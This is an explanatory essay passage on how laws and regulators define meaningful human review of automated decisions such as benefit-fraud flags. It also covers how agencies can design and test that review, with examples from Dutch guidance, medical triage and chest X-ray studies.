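In June 2026 the interior ministry responded to the study, stating that the practices studied always include meaningful human intervention between the selection and any decision (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, 2026). This claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because the study recorded what organisations said about themselves. The ministry accepts that the findings do not apply to public bodies in general. It plans research into when a specific law on automated selection would protect people better.

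### The AI Act, Britain and the American states

The GDPR applies to decisions about individuals, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include recruitment and assessing creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

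These duties require much more than a formal power to override, but most concern the overseer's understanding of the system. An official could be fully trained, know the model's error rate and have a working override button, yet have no information that distinguishes Ruth from her neighbour. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometrics. As a rule, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it.

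The Dutch interior ministry is helping to develop a separate standard for testing profiling algorithms that fall outside the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act was due to apply to the high-risk uses mentioned above from 2 August 2026, unless legislators first adopted a postponement that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025. That proposal would delay the duties until December 2027 at the latest.

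The Commission also proposed to reword Article 22 of the GDPR. Among other changes, the new wording would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. A proposal has no legal effect until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. In June 2026, the Dutch ministry was still describing Article 22 as a prohibition.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced the general prohibition with permission subject to safeguards, while keeping tighter restrictions for sensitive data. The new rules have applied since February 2026. An organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling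 produced the decision. The Act does not list the information a reviewer needs, but it allows ministers to specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

California has the clearest wording in the United States. Its privacy regulator has issued rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing and employment. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, has the authority to change the decision, and analyses both the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision. Consumers can generally opt out of a fully automated decision, but in many cases a business may instead offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, and the rules do not cover public agencies.

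Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave people a right to correct wrong data and to appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature later postponed the law and reconsidered its contents, so the 2024 wording may not reflect what companies have to do now.

### Power to change a result and grounds for changing it

The rules differ on whether a review would count as meaningful human intervention if the official has training, time and full authority to clear people, but sees only a score and the data behind it.

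| Rule | Must the reviewer be able to change the result? | Must the reviewer look beyond the score? |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidelines | Yes | Yes, at all relevant data, but with no express duty to seek new facts |
| SCHUFA ruling | Not decisive if the score largely determines the outcome | Not addressed |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Yes | Yes, to check whether the assumption is true of the person |
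| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Generally no |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |
| California's rules | Yes | Yes, at any other relevant information |

The official would probably satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the result would depend on how closely the official followed the score. The Dutch authority's test is the hardest to pass, because the official could not check the assumption about Ruth's son. California's rules would also disqualify a reviewer who ignored a payslip in the file. They are less clear about a business that has collected only the score. Its reviewer could argue that there was no other information to analyse, unless a consumer supplied some on appeal.

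None of these rules requires an agency to show that the information its reviewers see helps them tell correct flags from wrong ones, so an official could comply by carefully reading a document that looks the same whether the flag is correct or wrong.

The Dutch requirement also works better for past facts than for predictions. An official can check whether Ruth's son has a job. A lender's employee can verify an applicant's income, but the assumption that people with that income often default will still be a statement about a group.

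## How to design a review that can change results, and test whether it does

An agency can meet every legal test for human involvement and still leave Ruth flagged. Someone in her city has to decide what appears on the official's screen, which records the official may request, and how many files the official must finish in a day. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has given detailed advice on these choices. It consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published the final version that July.

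### From opening the file to signing the decision

People tend to hold on to whatever they learn first, which is called anchoring. An official who first sees the words "potential fraudster" will probably read the rest of the file with fraud in mind. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that even showing a score in red can suggest guilt, and that a score of 0.5 means little without an explanation of its basis. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. Ruth's city could instead open the file with what she declared and the question of whether her son has a job.

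The city could also have officials record a preliminary decision before they see the score, a technique called cognitive forcing. Green cites two studies in which it helped people work with an algorithm. The technique takes longer, and officials may defend their first decision against a correct score. It also gives them no new information, so they still can't tell Ruth from her neighbour.

Explaining the score to officials may not improve their review, though agencies often hope it will. Green reports studies in which explanations did not improve people's use of predictions and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. The Dutch authority still wants officials to understand how the algorithm reaches its results. These positions are compatible if the explanation gives the official something to check. For example, an official can check "the son may have unreported pay" against a wage record,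 but "high risk because of a child over 19" only justifies the score.

Officials then need permission to obtain that record. A small detail can be enough to clear someone. In the authority's examples, a misplaced comma makes an amount look fraudulent, or an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. In another example, a manager sees that a monitoring system has linked a warning to the wrong employee, but nobody has shown the manager how to correct the error. However, data protection law limits what an agency may collect, and a request for information can itself be a burden.

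Sometimes only the person affected knows the decisive fact. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines five advisers at Georgia State University who used an early-warning system for students at risk of dropping out. The advisers held 5,269 meetings, and their notes mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances that an algorithm using administrative data would have missed. But the advisers were there to help, and a claimant under suspicion may be less open. An official will probably learn more from Ruth by asking whether her son works, and what could prove it, than by telling her her claim is under review.

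All this takes time. The Dutch authority sets no minimum, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops recorded what participants thought of these approaches, but not how many errors each one caught. In a benefit office, reviewers who concentrated on borderline scores would also fail to properly review the cases of innocent people with very high scores.

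Before setting a threshold, a city can work out how much time the reviews will take. If a proper check takes half an hour, 500 flags require 250 hours, or nearly seven weeks of one official's time. If the city can't spare that time, it should flag fewer people.

The British Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement, and an official has to accept or reject each recommendation. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for accepting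 or rejecting them. In its August 2025 complaint to the regulator, Privacy International reported that lawyers for some of the migrants say officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons.

These documents show that disagreeing takes more work, but not how many wrong recommendations officials accepted. Fear of blame can also discourage officials from disagreeing. When Polish employment offices introduced a profiling algorithm, staff were told in a handbook that the system recorded every change they made, and a trainer warned that the ministry would check. Staff rarely went against the algorithm, according to research that the Dutch authority cites.

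The city could require officials to state briefly which fact about the person supports their decision, whether they confirm or override a flag. Requiring a reason only for overrides may prevent some mistakes if reviewers usually override for bad reasons, and there were bail judges whose overrides mostly made outcomes worse. But an official who confirms Ruth's flag without looking for a wage record also makes a mistake, and wouldn't have to give a reason under that rule. Requiring reasons for both adds work to every confirmed case, and officials may start pasting in standard phrases. That is harder to do in a field for a particular document than in one for a general justification.

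### The Dutch guidance and its critics

The Dutch authority groups its advice under four headings and says that it is not a checklist:

- **People:** what a human can add to the algorithm's result, and the knowledge this requires.
- **Technology and design:** how the screen, the order of the data and routine influence the reviewer.
- **Process:** when the reviewer comes in, with how much time, authority and support.
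- **Governance:** how the organisation documents, teaches and tests the review, and remains responsible for the outcome.

Few people are experts in both benefit law and statistics, so the authority suggests teams that combine the two kinds of expertise. It also says managers should be able to assess officials' work without punishing them for honest mistakes. It recommends trying out an algorithm with its future reviewers before introducing it, to find out how long they need and which facts they lack. The authority expects a lot from training, but according to Green, training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output.

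Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises comments on the draft from public bodies, companies and academics. Several asked what legal status the document would have. Others asked whether an algorithm was a suitable tool for some decisions. Some argued that reviewers should never receive a finished decision from an algorithm, because people should be involved earlier.

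Respondents also argued that meaningful intervention is impossible if nobody can explain the model, as with some machine learning. This claim is too strong when a decision depends on a past fact that a document can settle, but it is more convincing when the decision depends on a prediction.

The most serious objection was about responsibility. Respondents warned that organisations could blame individual reviewers for errors that result from much broader choices, and that having reviewers could make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. They also raised "policy washing", where political decisions are built into technology and nobody later takes responsibility for them. The authority's draft had also cautioned that focusing on the details of a review can hide a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical however carefully people make it.

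Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announces the final version of the regulator's advice, confirms that the advice does not settle when an outcome counts as a decision or when it affects someone significantly, though respondents had asked about both. An agency can therefore follow the advice closely and still not know whether the law requires it to have a reviewer.

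### What an override rate leaves out

The easiest thing to measure is how often officials reject the system's result. The Dutch authority treats this rate as a starting point for further investigation, and an invented example shows why it can't be more than that. Three teams each review the 500 flags in Ruth's city, of which 150 are correct, and each team clears 100 people.

| | Innocent people cleared | Overpaid people cleared | Override rate | Precision after review |
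|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that checks wage records | 98 | 2 | 20% | 37% |
| Team that clears people at random | 70 | 30 | 20% | 30% |
| Team that trusts confident claimants | 50 | 50 | 20% | 25% |

The third team makes the selection worse, but has the same override rate as the first. Setting a target for the override rate would not help either. Green points out that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, which gives agencies a reason to want more overrides, whether or not those overrides are right. Green adds that if a system needs constant correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

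To tell the teams apart, the city needs cases whose correct outcome it knows. It can create some by planting errors, which the Dutch authority calls mystery shopping. The city might mix 50 wrong flags and 50 correct ones into the officials' normal work. It needs both kinds because an official who clears everybody would catch every wrong flag. If the officials clear 40 of the 50 wrong flags, they catch about 80% of such errors, though with so few cases the true figure could be from 67% to 89%.

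Different errors test different things. A mistyped amount tests whether officials read the file, while a correctly calculated flag on an innocent person tests whether they look for anything outside it, so the city has to prepare a wage record that they can request. However, officials can't phone an invented claimant, and the authority warns that those who feel watched may become less willing to question the algorithm openly. The city should therefore use the results to improve the review, and has to make sure that no planted case leads to a real penalty.

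In a blind second review, another official receives a random sample of real files, without the score or the first official's decision, and decides each case again. Agreement alone proves little, because two officials who each clear 20% of people at random will agree 68% of the time. The second official therefore needs more time and better records than the first, so that their decisions can serve as a reasonable standard. The sample must include people whom the first official cleared, or the city will never discover the overpayments it missed. Unless the city takes the sample before sending out its decisions, it will have to reopen some innocent people's cases after telling them the matter is closed.

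Neither method finds people whom the system missed. To find them, the city has to check some unflagged people at random. In Ruth's city, 850 of the 9,500 unflagged claimants have received too much. A random sample of 500 would contain about 45 of them, though chance could put the number anywhere between about 33 and 57. The city could use the sample to estimate how many overpayments the system misses, but only to within a few hundred. The Dutch authority suggests mixing these files with the flagged ones so that officials can't assume every file on their desk is suspicious. A serious drawback of random checks is that about 455 people who did nothing wrong would face one. A light check against existing records would be easier to defend.

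### Whether reviewers know something the model does not

An agency may also want to know whether its officials contribute information the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's does not answer this. For example, a doctor may notice something important that a formula ignores and still be less accurate overall than the formula by weighing everything else badly.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether an official uses information beyond the recorded data. If the official's decisions correlate with the true outcomes among people whose data are identical, the official must have used something beyond those data.

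The test pairs cases with identical data and measures how exchanging the human decisions in each pair would change the number of errors. If an official correctly clears Ruth and correctly keeps her neighbour flagged, exchanging the two decisions would make both wrong. If both women had the same outcome, or the official had treated them alike, the exchange would not change the number of errors.

Suppose that in 80 of 100 such pairs, exchanging the two decisions does not affect accuracy. In each of the other 20, one person was overpaid, the other was not, and the official cleared exactly one of them. Someone with no extra information would clear the right person in about 10 of these pairs. If the official does so in 16, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is 0.6%. Alur and colleagues estimate this probability by computer. Their program exchanges the decisions in each pair with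 a probability of one half, repeats this many times and counts how often the shuffled decisions are at least as accurate as the real ones.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel, whom doctors had to either admit or discharge. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates these patients' risk from nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within that time.

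| | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients at risk who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught almost as many patients at risk as the doctors did and sent more of the others home. Yet among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the doctors' two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in only 2. Chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 1,000 trials. The doctors evidently knew something that the score did not include. It might have been whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but the test can't show what it was.

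It also doesn't show that the doctors should make the final decision. The other 956 pairs provided no evidence about the doctors' knowledge, mostly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone. The result suggests that the hospital could do better by combining the score with what doctors learn from patients than by relying on either alone.

A benefit agency would face two further difficulties. First, it needs to know whether its officials were right about the people they cleared, and it can't treat the officials' own findings as the truth, because then every unjustified bill would count as evidence of their skill. Second, the decision itself may change the outcome. Schechtman and colleagues adapted the test to the advisers at Georgia State and estimated that about two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information an algorithm lacked. But they also proved that records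 of decisions and outcomes can't establish this by themselves, since a student may do well because the adviser helped rather than because the adviser chose the right student.

Pairs with identical data also become rare when a model reads an X-ray or an entire case file. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that no model in a chosen class can usefully tell apart. If X again stands for the data and Y for the true outcome, the predictions of every model *f* in the class must have almost no connection with Y within such a group *S*:

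|Cov(*f*(X), Y | X ∈ *S*)| ≤ α

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small number. If human judgements still correlate with the outcomes within the group, they add information that none of these models captures.

The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from a public competition to detect a collapsed lung. On average, the three radiologists were no better than the models. But all eight models reported a collapse for 148 patients (29.6%). Within this group, the radiologists correctly ruled out a collapse for 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients without one, but missed 16%, 27% and 7% of the real cases. An agency could use a result like this to send only such cases to a human.

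The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no additional information of the kind Ruth's wage record provides. They noticed something in the image that the eight models had missed. A better model might detect it too, so an agency that replaces its model would have to repeat the test to see whether its reviewers still add anything. The researchers also treated the majority view of five other radiologists as the truth, which may favour people with the same training.

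### Green's case for proving oversight first

Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidelines on human oversight of government algorithms and found that none required anyone to test how well people would work with a system before introducing it. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by computer, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" involvement. Green argues that these policies assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research shows they do this poorly. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff who are then asked to find its mistakes.

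On this account, ineffective oversight is harmful because it reassures the public that a flawed system is safe and shifts blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software, the software companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, who could have been more careful but had not decided to buy the software. The chief had himself admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

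Green proposes that agencies justify a system in two stages before using it. First, the agency explains in writing why an algorithm is appropriate. Green would ban some uses outright and normally leave decisions that need a lot of individual discretion to people. If staff will work with the algorithm, the agency must show that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Developers would experiment first with lay people, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and then with the officials who will use the system. Monitoring would continue once the system is in use. Second, the public or an elected body must approve the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

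Placing the burden of proof on the agency seems right, since it chooses the system and holds the data needed to test it. But the evidence against human oversight is less general than Green suggests. Much of it concerns predictions, not facts that an official can look up. Lay people in an online experiment can't request wage records, so a poor result there would be weak evidence about review in a well-equipped benefit office.

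The proposal would also be expensive. A large agency could run the trials, but a small city might have to give up a useful system because it can't afford to prove that its review works. Its officials would then go on making decisions that nobody has tested. Green replies, correctly, that an agency can reform its decisions without adopting the algorithm, but those reforms may be untested as well. A reasonable compromise would require the full procedure only where the consequences are serious, as Green does, and let agencies with the same system and kind of review share their results.

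Public approval may not protect benefit claimants, because they are a minority in most places and voters may be happy to approve a system that burdens only them. Members of an elected council can be held accountable for approving the system, but their approval does not show that the selection is free of discrimination.

Green argues that even perfect oversight would make unjust systems harder to oppose, because the agency could point to the oversight's success. An agency deserves some credit if its reviews prevent wrongful bills, but it should still have to defend its choice of whom to investigate, even if its reviewers pass every test.
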